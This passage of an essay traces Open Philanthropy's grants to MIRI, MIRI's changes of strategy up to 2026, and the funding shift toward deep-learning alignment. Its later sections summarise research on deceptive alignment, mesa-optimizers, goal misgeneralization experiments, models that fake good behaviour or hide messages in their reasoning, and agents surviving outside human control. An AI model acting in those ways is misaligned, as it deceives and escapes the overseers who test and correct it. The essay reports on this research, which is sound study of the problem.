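| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Committee vote |

According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the 2017 grant was conditional on MIRI being able to raise the other half of its budget elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs, to keep the organisation from depending on it too heavily.

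By 2020 Open Philanthropy had gone past that limit. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the rest of the 2019 grant would provide $4.38 million a year for two years, or about 60% of its expected budget. That implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year, compared with $2 million in 2016. Open Philanthropy's yearly support had grown almost ninefold, because MIRI's budget had more than tripled and Open Philanthropy's share of it had risen from a quarter to about 60%.

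The four grants total $14.6 million, though records differ. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists only $6,243,750 for 2020 because Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to provide the other $1.46 million. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with Delo, and other funders paid his share.

MIRI also received money for purposes other than its own research, so adding up grants by recipient could overstate the funding for that research. Open Philanthropy gave it $150,000 to help programmers and other technical people move into AI safety. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* records $50,000 that passed through MIRI to a separate group.

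The $14.6 million is an upper limit on what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI for agent foundations in these grants, because all four were general support, which MIRI could also spend on the machine-learning research it had begun in 2016. The 2017 grant also paid for engineers and support staff, and MIRI planned to spend part of the 2019 grant on workshops, internships and a summer programme.

### Why funding rose after a sceptical verdict

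New evidence partly explains why Open Philanthropy increased its funding for MIRI in 2017. But the favorable review of logical induction was mainly evidence against the criticism that MIRI's mathematics was unimpressive, and much weaker evidence against the criticism that it would not help with neural networks.

New evidence does not explain the later increases. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as before. It said the same in 2020, when it gave almost three times as much.

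Open Philanthropy had changed how it set the grant amounts. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisors. Each member proposed how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Members could also save some of the budget for later. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals.

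Averaging the amounts that members propose gives an enthusiastic minority influence. Suppose four members want to give an organisation $2 million and a fifth wants to give $12 million. The average is $4 million, twice what most of them wanted. Open Philanthropy chose averages over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement. This could help research that only a few people believe in, even if nobody changes their mind.

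The committee's task also differed from the one in 2016, because members had to compare whole organisations and consider how much more money each could use, and MIRI was growing. Open Philanthropy admitted that it was not vetting these organisations as thoroughly as it wanted to, and that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. The large grant in 2020 is therefore weak evidence that Open Philanthropy's opinion of agent foundations had improved.

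Open Philanthropy had serious doubts about the quality and relevance of the research before large language models became important, but it still increased its support. Late in 2020, months after receiving its largest grant, MIRI itself reported that its main recent research effort had failed. The grants therefore do not fit a simple account in which funders saw poor results and withdrew their money.

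### Judging research that few people understand

If reviewers are as likely to be impressed by a dead end as by real progress, neither a good review nor a bad one helps to tell the two apart. MIRI therefore could not consistently dismiss all the reviews of 2016 on these grounds and treat the praise of 2017 as proof of progress. It could reasonably argue that logical induction was a more complete result, whose value an expert could see without long conversations. Still, the favourable evidence was one person's opinion, and a funder that consults enough experts may eventually find one who is enthusiastic about weak work.

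People who know enough to judge such research also tend to have their own research agendas. As MIRI noted, all four advisors had recently co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on the kind of safety research that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. In the anonymized reviews, one advisor listed better approaches, including papers by Christiano and Steinhardt, but warned that the list was very biased. Olah later became a leading interpretability researcher, and Amodei now runs Anthropic. Christiano, the advisor most familiar with MIRI's questions, was also the most optimistic about its work, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether his optimism came from expertise or from sympathy with the approach.

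More outside reviewers would have helped Open Philanthropy judge how difficult the proofs were, but not whether advanced AI would resemble the agents in them. Judging that required a forecast about AI, and logicians have no special expertise in making one. Soares thought MIRI chose its problems based on mathematical intuitions that were very hard to explain to others. He hoped people could judge those intuitions more objectively once MIRI had a record of solving or failing to solve its problems.

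## MIRI's withdrawal from technical research

MIRI, the largest employer in agent foundations, let its agent foundations team go in June 2024, when it had enough reserves for roughly two years of spending. It had changed its main strategy three times in the previous eleven years. In December 2020, it announced that a research programme it had begun in 2017, separate from its agent foundations work, had "largely failed".

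### From outreach to mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence meant greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on how to make such AI safe. According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI mainly tried to build communities of people who cared about the problem from about 2006 to 2012.

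In early 2013 MIRI's staff spent dozens of hours on planning, consulted more than 20 outside advisors and chose to do less public outreach and more mathematics. MIRI (2013) doubted that further outreach would achieve much, and more prestigious groups at Oxford and Cambridge were taking it up. Mathematicians could also work on a clearly stated problem without first accepting MIRI's views about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, commented on one draft result within hours of it appearing on MIRI's blog. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one of MIRI's leaders gave another reason for starting on technical work, "since no one else will". The work was also cheap, as a workshop for four to eight people cost about $5,000.

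MIRI's leaders confirmed these priorities in MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), and MIRI published its first agent foundations agenda the same year.

### The confidential programme of 2017

By 2017 MIRI's senior staff expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, sooner than before. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) cites AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, as one reason. Within a few months, AlphaGo had gone from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best, using fairly general methods and a lot of computing power. MIRI's researchers still disagreed about timing, but on average they now thought it moderately more likely that AGI would arrive before 2035.

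Slow research was less likely to pay off if less time remained, so MIRI began exploring new directions and kept them private. MIRI (2017) told donors that its work on agent foundations continued, but the published work got less attention. Soares rated MIRI's progress in each area from 1 to 5. He had given the 2016 work on logical uncertainty and a related problem a 5, and he forecast a 2 for 2017, partly because of how many hours researchers would spend on it.

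*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described the aims of the new programme but not its technical details. MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's numbers in training. The alternative would be as broadly useful but would produce systems people could understand from the start.

Soares explained the worry about gradient descent by comparing it with evolution. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting things that merely tended to go along with this, and they now use birth control. A network selected for good results in training could likewise end up pursuing something else. Soares thought this could happen with any powerful search for systems that perform well, if nobody understood what the search was producing.

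The new work differed from agent foundations mostly in its methods. MIRI's staff built software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Agent foundations needed an unusual kind of mathematician, but MIRI thought good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new programme. It could therefore put more money and people to use. MIRI's spending rose from $1.75 million in 2016 to about $6 million in 2019. By the end of 2019, it had added eight research staff in two years and expected a ninth to bring the team to 20 (MIRI 2019).

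Both programmes aimed at what Soares called "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. He gave the example of a child thinking about infinity, who might reason that if 8 + ∞ = ∞, then subtracting ∞ from both sides gives 8 = 0. Mathematicians eventually found definitions that avoid such nonsense, and Soares thought the concept of "optimization" still needed similar work. He warned that people who saw no value in logical induction would probably see none in the new programme either.

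### Why MIRI stopped publishing most of its research

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. It feared that a better theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and it could not tell in advance which results would do so.

Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain why some alignment results might be safe to share and others might not. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so if a quantity lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This method limits errors without making computers faster, and a similar result in alignment would be safe to share. Probability theory does not by itself identify cats in photographs, but it was central to the discovery of the machine-learning methods that do. MIRI's researchers had also noticed that they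 thought more freely at closed retreats, where they did not have to check each idea for dangerous uses.

Soares expected the policy of not publishing to make it harder for MIRI to recruit people and get useful criticism. He also expected it to make fundraising harder, because donors would see less of the work. He wrote that these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and that it now seemed workable partly because money was less of a constraint.

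### The 2020 statement and what it covered

In December 2019 Soares reported "steady progress" on the new programme, though it was slower than he had expected. He was disappointed by the results so far but expected exciting ones "reasonably soon". MIRI planned to hire about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

A year later MIRI (2020) published his statement that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Progress had been too slow given how soon AGI might arrive. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders were even less able to judge because they had not seen the technical work.

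In the same announcement, MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of 2020. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" let the boundary between an agent and its environment depend on how someone chooses to divide up a situation, whereas traditional models assume the boundary is fixed. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities a reasoner can consider. Any real machine may face this problem, because the world is more complicated than any model the machine could hold.

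The failure of the 2017 programme is still weak evidence about agent foundations. Soares had described the two as closely connected, and they shared the premise that a small group could clarify the basic concepts before AGI arrived. But he did not blame the failure on any result in agent foundations.

MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and said their next project would probably not resemble the approaches popular outside MIRI, so they were not abandoning theory for interpretability or evaluations. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the 2017 work, and others started new experiments.

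MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 searching for a new plan. It kept supporting both programmes on a smaller scale, debated with other alignment researchers, and published its increasingly bleak views, including Yudkowsky's description of the situation in late 2021 as "incredibly grim". The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

### Policy and communications from 2023

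MIRI's leaders chose a new strategy in 2023, after OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proved more impressive than some of them had expected. The models made it seem more plausible that developers could build dangerous AI with few or no further breakthroughs, which would leave less time for alignment research.

The public and policymakers were also more receptive than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new AI training runs. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a Senate forum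 that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

MIRI's first objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments would not agree to that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. Its communications would support this policy work, and research would probably rank below both.

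MIRI thought the policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. It had become less hopeful about technical solutions and more hopeful about public persuasion. When two plans both have a poor chance, a modest change in either estimate can reverse their ranking, so MIRI could change strategy without concluding that its earlier research was worthless.

Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should not try to align smarter-than-human AI until they had enhanced human intelligence, for example by running copies of human minds on computers. The smarter people who resulted would then work on alignment. On this view, even good results from today's alignment researchers are a weak reason to make such research the main plan.

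The change reversed MIRI's earlier reasoning about its own strengths. In 2013 it left outreach to better-known institutions. In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI should work directly on the central problems because outreach and field-building already made up a large majority of the research activity motivated by AGI safety. By 2023 he and MIRI's other leaders had far less hope that direct work would succeed in time.

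### Lisa Thiergart's dissent

Lisa Thiergart, who helped with the 2024 strategy update, disagreed with it in a published footnote. Thiergart accepted that MIRI could help in the short term by campaigning for effective regulation, but thought it had more to offer through research in the medium and long term. Thiergart believed MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research and hire more empirical researchers.

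Thiergart wanted the research to serve regulators, for example by working out how safety standards could use measurements properly. Experience in agent foundations could help MIRI produce theoretical frameworks for this. Technical arguments, ideally based on experiments, could then persuade government science advisors and decision-makers at AI companies. Thiergart thought this approach, along with building a scientific consensus, was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

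Even in the published dissent from within MIRI, Thiergart favoured more empirical work and valued theory partly for its use in regulation. The proposal would not have restored the old agent foundations programme. MIRI later built up a technical governance team that does research for policymakers. This meets part of Thiergart's request, though much of the team's work concerns how to halt AI development.

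### The end of the agent foundations team

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced, they became more pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time, and they turned to other priorities. MIRI praised the team for "stellar work".

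MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different research focus, or using fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and manages money for a group that has no legal organisation of its own. MIRI already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. The leaders decided that a complete separation "made the most sense", but the newsletter did not explain why they rejected the other two options.

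Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Dealing with the decision and then looking for grants and jobs took up much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year. In August Demski still had no funding.

One reader of the newsletter objected that the decision did not fit MIRI's own policy. The reader argued that a pause in AI development is useful because it gives people time, and that solving the problems agent foundations researchers study is an obvious use of that time. Even if MIRI hoped to leave alignment to a more intelligent generation, the reader added, that generation would benefit from as much earlier work as possible.

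Another commenter argued that people should maximise "the product of timeline delay and rate of alignment insights". By this measure, a ten-year pause that yields one useful insight a year is worth as much as a one-year pause that yields ten, and a pause of any length is worth nothing if nobody is making progress on alignment.

A MIRI staff member replied that the organization still paid for some alignment research and expected to support more. Its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations between them to keep funding it themselves, although the staff member thought it was good that the research existed. MIRI was also open to projects that would be valuable only if a pause happened.

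This reply only partly answers the objection. MIRI said it ended the work because results would come too late, but MIRI (2024) also hoped for a halt lasting "a very long time". Such a halt would remove the deadline that had made Soares and Yudkowsky pessimistic about agent foundations.

MIRI's position is easier to defend if the pause is long and secure, because the world could then rebuild the field by training new researchers after the pause began. If the pause might be short or fragile, researchers need to be ready when it starts. A commenter on the 2024 strategy update made this point about research on copying human minds into computers. It also applies to agent foundations, perhaps more strongly, because few people can do the work and new ones take years to train.

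The objection is stronger against ending the research than against moving it out of MIRI. One reader first thought the decision was "a really bad move" and drafted an open letter against it, but changed their mind after talking with the team. The researchers could raise their own money and set their own agendas instead of working for an organisation that had lost hope in their work. Another reader thought funders who disliked MIRI's politics might now be willing to support the team. These advantages depended on the team finding other funding, which took time.

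### Whether MIRI ran short of money

MIRI's spending fell after 2020, but it stayed far above its level when agent foundations was the main programme.

| Year | MIRI's spending | Main priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.75 million | Agent foundations |
| 2019 | About $6 million | The 2017 programme |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | The 2017 programme, until its failure |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Looking for a new plan |
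| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Policy and communications |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million | Policy and communications |
| 2026 | $8 million (median projection) | Policy and communications |

MIRI had funds available when it made each of its major decisions after 2017. It held no year-end fundraiser in 2020, even as it announced the failure, because it had received its largest grant from Open Philanthropy and about $2 million from others that year. Its next fundraiser was in December 2025. MIRI (2024) expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

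Earlier in 2024, while its leaders were deciding the team's future, MIRI had expected its reserves to fall below two years of spending. Lower costs and a rising stock market prevented this. The leaders may therefore have felt less financially secure than MIRI turned out to be, but they could still have paid the team.

A rough calculation suggests that keeping the agent foundations team would have made little difference to MIRI's finances. McAleese counted ten MIRI staff in agent foundations. If each cost $200,000 a year, the team would have cost $2 million a year. Keeping them for the second half of 2024 would have cost $1 million, leaving reserves of $15 million. MIRI expected to spend $6.5–7 million in 2025 without them, so it would have needed $8.5–9 million with them. The reserves would have lasted about 1.7 years, below MIRI's target of two. But in 2019, while hiring quickly for research,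 MIRI had described reserves of 1.25–1.5 years as "exactly where we want to be".

A general shortage of funds does not explain why MIRI turned down fiscal sponsorship, which could have cost it even less if outside donors had funded the team. The leaders' loss of hope in the research is a better explanation, although the demands on their staff's time and attention may also have mattered.

There is little sign that MIRI changed its strategy to attract donors. At the end of 2024 it did not know how many supporters of its alignment research would also fund policy and communications. It thought the new work might be easier to fund, because more people now worried about AI and the argument was simpler, but it also thought fundraising might be harder and was prepared to scale back.

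In December 2025, MIRI asked for $6 million in its first fundraiser under the new strategy and raised $3.4 million. Individual donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, gave $1.6 million in matching money. The total was still the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered another $2.9 million, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, gave $10 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), these donations together roughly tripled its reserves.

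Moskovitz's gift was larger than any of Open Philanthropy's four general-support grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020, and about two-thirds of their total. It came more than two years after MIRI changed its priorities, so it cannot have caused the change. It shows that MIRI could attract large sums after it had stopped being mainly a research organisation.

### What the newer money pays for

Before the fundraiser, MIRI (2025) said it wanted to hire more people and expand its campaign against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It had spent much of 2025 promoting Yudkowsky and Soares's bestselling book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About seven people, including Yudkowsky and Soares, worked on communications.

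MIRI's projected budget for 2026 allotted $3.2 million to outreach, $2.6 million to operations and $2.3 million to research. The technical governance team does most of the work in the research category. It studies questions such as how governments could monitor the computing power used to train advanced AI, and has drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. MIRI said it still supported "a small amount" of its own technical alignment research, but the budget did not list a separate figure for it. Little of the money donated in 2026 is therefore likely to reach agent foundations.

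MIRI's output in 2026 reflects these priorities. In June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI, and listed six new papers by the technical governance team for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. In early December, none of the six latest posts on MIRI's website was about agent foundations. They included a memo on AI agents that could survive outside human control and another on China's willingness to discuss AI governance. By then, Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky had also endorsed, on MIRI's behalf, a statement about the danger of extinction.

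## How large language models changed which subproblems funders paid for

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisors thought MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Large language models made that scenario look much more probable. This gave funders who agreed with the advisors a reason to move money away from agent foundations, even though language models had not refuted any of its theorems.

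Suppose a funder thinks theory has a 10% chance of being useful if deep learning succeeds early, and a 40% chance otherwise. If the funder puts the chance of early success at 20%, theory has a 34% chance of being useful overall. If the funder raises that estimate to 80%, theory's overall chance drops to 16%.

Open Philanthropy issued two requests for proposals that reflected its view of the problem. In 2021 it asked only for projects on deep learning systems. In 2025 it allowed some theoretical work, but set a high bar for research on the nature of agency.

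### The argument for moving the money

The argument has four premises: powerful AI will come from deep learning, it may come soon, results about idealised agents will not carry over to it in time, and researchers can learn useful things from existing networks.

Paul Christiano made an early version of this argument in November 2016, the same year he advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI. He called AGI "prosaic" if people could build it without a fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, and he thought aligning it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. His evidence was that learning algorithms with a lot of computing power had done surprisingly well for decades, and he saw no convincing argument that they would stop short of AGI. He claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10%.

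He did not need a higher probability, because he guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. At that ratio, a 10% chance of early AI deserves slightly more weight than a 90% chance of late AI, since 0.1 × 10 is more than 0.9 × 1. Early AI would also be more likely to be prosaic.

People still disagree about giving extra weight to scenarios where AI comes early. A writer in *Broad Timelines* defends it, partly because early AI would be riskier and partly because it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. The research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026) argues that the usual case for it omits major reasons to prepare for later AI. If Forethought is right, even funders who think AI will probably come early have less reason to neglect slow research.

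Christiano also rejected the idea that researchers should wait until they knew what advanced AI would look like. If the right alignment method depends on the network's design, and researchers bet on the most likely design, which has a 25% chance of being used, then knowing the design in advance would speed them up at most fourfold. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought prosaic AGI was probably impossible to align. Christiano replied that nobody had a rigorous argument for this, and that if it was true, people needed to find out early so that they could agree not to build such systems.

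### What language models added

OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, gave researchers a concrete system to try to align. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy proposed working on models that already were, or could become, better than people at a particular task. For example, GPT-3 might know more medicine than the people who rate its answers, and the problem would be how those people could train it to give the best health advice it can. Cotra saw this as a small version of the problem of supervising a superintelligent system. Cotra was expressing a personal view, and wrote in March 2021 that Open Philanthropy was very uncertain whether to prioritise such work and was not seeking applications. By August, however, it had drafted a request for proposals.

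Forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive also moved earlier. Cotra's 2020 forecast, based on estimates of the computing power such a system would need, centred on the 2050s. By 2022 Cotra had moved the date to about 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the 2020 forecast's disputed assumptions held up, but its date was about 20 years too late.

Some forecasters changed their minds when they used the models themselves. *Updating my AI timelines* describes how using ChatGPT and other language models removed one forecaster's doubt about what such systems could learn to do. The forecaster did not think GPT-3.5 had major new abilities, and attributed the change to their own previous ignorance.

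Between 2021 and 2025, Open Philanthropy came to expect that AI might automate work much sooner. In its draft *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021), staff called it plausible that "later this century" AI would do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy wanted to prepare for the chance that AI could automate most knowledge workers' tasks "in just a few years".

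All this is good evidence that powerful AI will come from deep learning and may come soon. It is much weaker evidence that results about idealised agents will not carry over to such systems. A theory of logical uncertainty may still be relevant to a model that writes well, for example. Funders based the second claim mainly on the record of agent foundations, which had not produced methods for aligning real systems, and on the time that basic research usually takes. Open Philanthropy noted in 2025 that fundamental research often needs years or decades to yield practical techniques. Research that takes 30 years can still help if AI is 40 years away, so shorter timelines weakened the case for theory even if it was as likely as before to succeed eventually.

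### From a thought experiment to a video game

At least one idea from the theoretical side carried over. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examined what happens when training produces a network with its own goal. MIRI supported the research, and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant was one of the paper's five authors.

A training algorithm searches for settings of a network's numbers that score well on an objective the programmers chose. Hubinger and colleagues considered a network that also searches, for instance through possible plans, and picks those that score well on an objective stored inside the network. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Training finds an internal objective that led to good scores, without anyone choosing it directly.

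The alignment problem can be divided into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means making the training objective match what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making the network's own objective match the training objective.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrated inner misalignment with a maze. A system gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. A system whose goal is to reach doors therefore gets the same training score as one whose goal is to reach red things. Their behaviour differs only in a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, where the second system would skilfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors.

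"Risks from Learned Optimization" raised particular concern about what it called deceptive alignment. A system that understood its training objective might pursue it only as a means to an end, behaving well until training ended and then following its own goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested something very close to the red-door example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for the right results. In one experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. It had learned to look for the colour rather than the shape.

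In another game, an agent had to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but this remedy works only if developers know which feature of the training environment to vary.

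A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was a good strategy. The test had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or merely failing. The test compares p_agt(τ), the probability of the agent's path τ assuming that it is trying to maximise some reward, with p_dev(τ), the probability of the same path assuming that it follows a fixed rule with no goal. "Goal misgeneralization" occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

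This definition made the worry measurable but left out part of it. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with an objective that a network uses in an internal search. They pointed out that behaviour alone cannot prove such a search exists, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. Langosco and colleagues inferred the agents' goals from behaviour. They showed that a trained system can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal. They did not show that it searches internally, and they did not test for deception. Determining whether a network searches would require looking inside it, which is a reason to fund interpretability.

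Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the definition to every kind of learning system and added the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the distinction between lost skill and a wrong goal matters in practice. If an agent predicts the results of its possible plans and chooses the plan it rates highest, better predictions will make it less clumsy. But if its ratings are biased, better predictions will also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal, so a change that normally improves a system could make it more dangerous.

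### The 2021 call

Open Philanthropy built its 2021 RFP around similar failures. Its draft listed two main ways that training large neural networks on human ratings could go wrong. First, people might be unable to judge complicated behaviour, and a sophisticated system might deliberately deceive them. Second, even if the ratings were good, the system might pursue a bad goal in situations unlike its training. The draft cited Hubinger and colleagues on systems that behave well in training so that people will deploy them. Theoretical work that MIRI had supported therefore helped define the problems Open Philanthropy would fund, though applicants had to study them in deep learning systems.

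The final call, which Open Philanthropy published in October 2021, had four directions:

- measuring and forecasting risks, such as how goal misgeneralization changes as systems improve
- techniques for giving better human feedback on tasks that are hard to judge
- interpretability, to find failures nobody had anticipated
- truthful and honest AI, which could help people judge a system by accurately reporting what it believes.

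None of the four directions was devoted to theory. When Open Philanthropy asked for public comments in August, it said it was unlikely to add or remove directions at that stage. One reader asked about research that applied equally to systems without deep learning. Open Philanthropy was open to suggestions for future calls and willing to fund such work within the existing directions, but would judge proposals by how well they addressed the problems of deep learning.

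The terms also suited experiments better than long theoretical programmes. Applicants could request up to $1 million for up to two years. The grants paid for individual projects, whereas MIRI's had been general support. Recipients had to report progress every six months and could not renew their grants, although Open Philanthropy might invite the best of them to apply for larger grants.

Two of the four advisors from the 2016 review helped write the directions. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote the one on measuring risks, according to *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, and Chris Olah wrote about interpretability. Language models may have made Open Philanthropy more confident in this way of dividing the problem, but its advisors had already preferred research on working systems for years.

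In *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, Open Philanthropy first reported a total of $14,459,002 for the resulting grants, with an award date of April 2022. It updated the total to $15,700,072 in March 2024. The later list of recipients adds three academics, Surya Ganguli, Daniel Kang and David Krueger, and omits four people whom the earlier list named without an institution. Grants to the three academics probably explain the $1.24 million increase, but Open Philanthropy did not publish an amount for each recipient. The updated total is the better figure for the whole programme, and it is slightly more than the $14.6 million that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in its four general-support grants.

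Most of the named recipients worked on neither interpretability nor evaluations. Of the 23 people on the later list, 15 worked on human feedback or truthful AI, five on interpretability, and two on measuring risks, which Open Philanthropy listed under "other". The call moved money towards deep learning in general, and interpretability received only part of it.

### The 2025 call

By 2025 Open Philanthropy had divided the problem much more finely, and nearly all of its categories concerned large language models.

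| | 2021 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $15.7 million granted | About $40 million planned |
| Categories | 4 directions | 21 areas in 5 groups |
| Size of grants | Usually up to $1 million | Typically $50,000 to $5 million |
| General support for organisations | No | Yes |
| Place for theory | No direction of its own | Two areas tied to real networks; a high bar for work on agency |

Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites. Four were about attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, or making them harder to attack. Two others were about models that fake good behaviour or hide messages in their written reasoning, and one was about practical uses of interpretability.

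The remaining favourite, estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour, was meant for people with strong theoretical backgrounds. If a model does something disastrous in one of every billion conversations, testers who sample a million conversations have only about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. But if people then have ten billion conversations with the model, it will happen about ten times. A mathematical method that uses the model's internal structure might estimate how likely such a failure is, even when testing alone cannot realistically find it.

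The other theoretical area was the study of inductive biases, or which solutions training tends to favour. Open Philanthropy said in *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants, that it preferred experiments to mathematics wherever experiments could answer the question. It required theorists to avoid relying on unrealistic assumptions and to check that real networks did not commonly violate their claims. *Logical Induction* would have had trouble meeting these conditions because its algorithm is impractical.

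The guide did invite research on the nature of agency, as part of an area called "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI". It suggested asking how to identify agents, and which kinds of superintelligent mind would remain stable when reflecting on themselves. MIRI used to study similar questions. But Open Philanthropy held proposals in this area and two others to a high standard, and advised applicants who had another option to choose that instead.

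Open Philanthropy explained that progress on agency had been "extremely difficult and divorced from real-world AI systems", and that the topic's intellectual appeal was "out of proportion to its tractability". It also admitted that it might lack the expertise to recognise useful proposals. It used similar language about designing more transparent kinds of network, so it was not singling out agent foundations.

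A funder's lack of expertise is a reason for caution, not evidence that the research is bad. Open Philanthropy had faced the same difficulty with MIRI in 2016. In 2025 it warned that its whole list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew, which were not necessarily the most important. The list is therefore not a reliable ranking of research by merit.

Open Philanthropy also treated weak results differently in different areas. It acknowledged that real-world applications of interpretability had "so far been limited", but made them one of its favourite topics. Researchers on agency also had few practical results, yet they faced a higher bar. This difference is easier to explain if Open Philanthropy thought interpretability was aimed at the right problem and could improve with more work than if it was rewarding past success.

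Some critics of the list wanted something other than more agent foundations. One commenter on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* found surprisingly little about how to build a system that does what its developer intends, and thought most of the areas were either evaluations or basic science that might be useful later. The commenter conceded that much of the missing work needed near-frontier models and a lot of computing power, so AI companies could do it more easily than universities. Another commenter doubted that ordinary projects of this kind would help much, because companies would find a method themselves if it also made models more useful, and probably would not use it if it did not. This commenter preferred more ambitious proposals, but Open Philanthropy had set a high bar for those too.

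### Whether today's models have the problems that matter

Researchers can study existing networks, but what they learn may not apply to systems much smarter than people. A superintelligent system with bad goals might behave well in every test in order to be deployed. A weaker model might pass the same tests because it has no such plan, so researchers would learn very little about the stronger system from its good behaviour.

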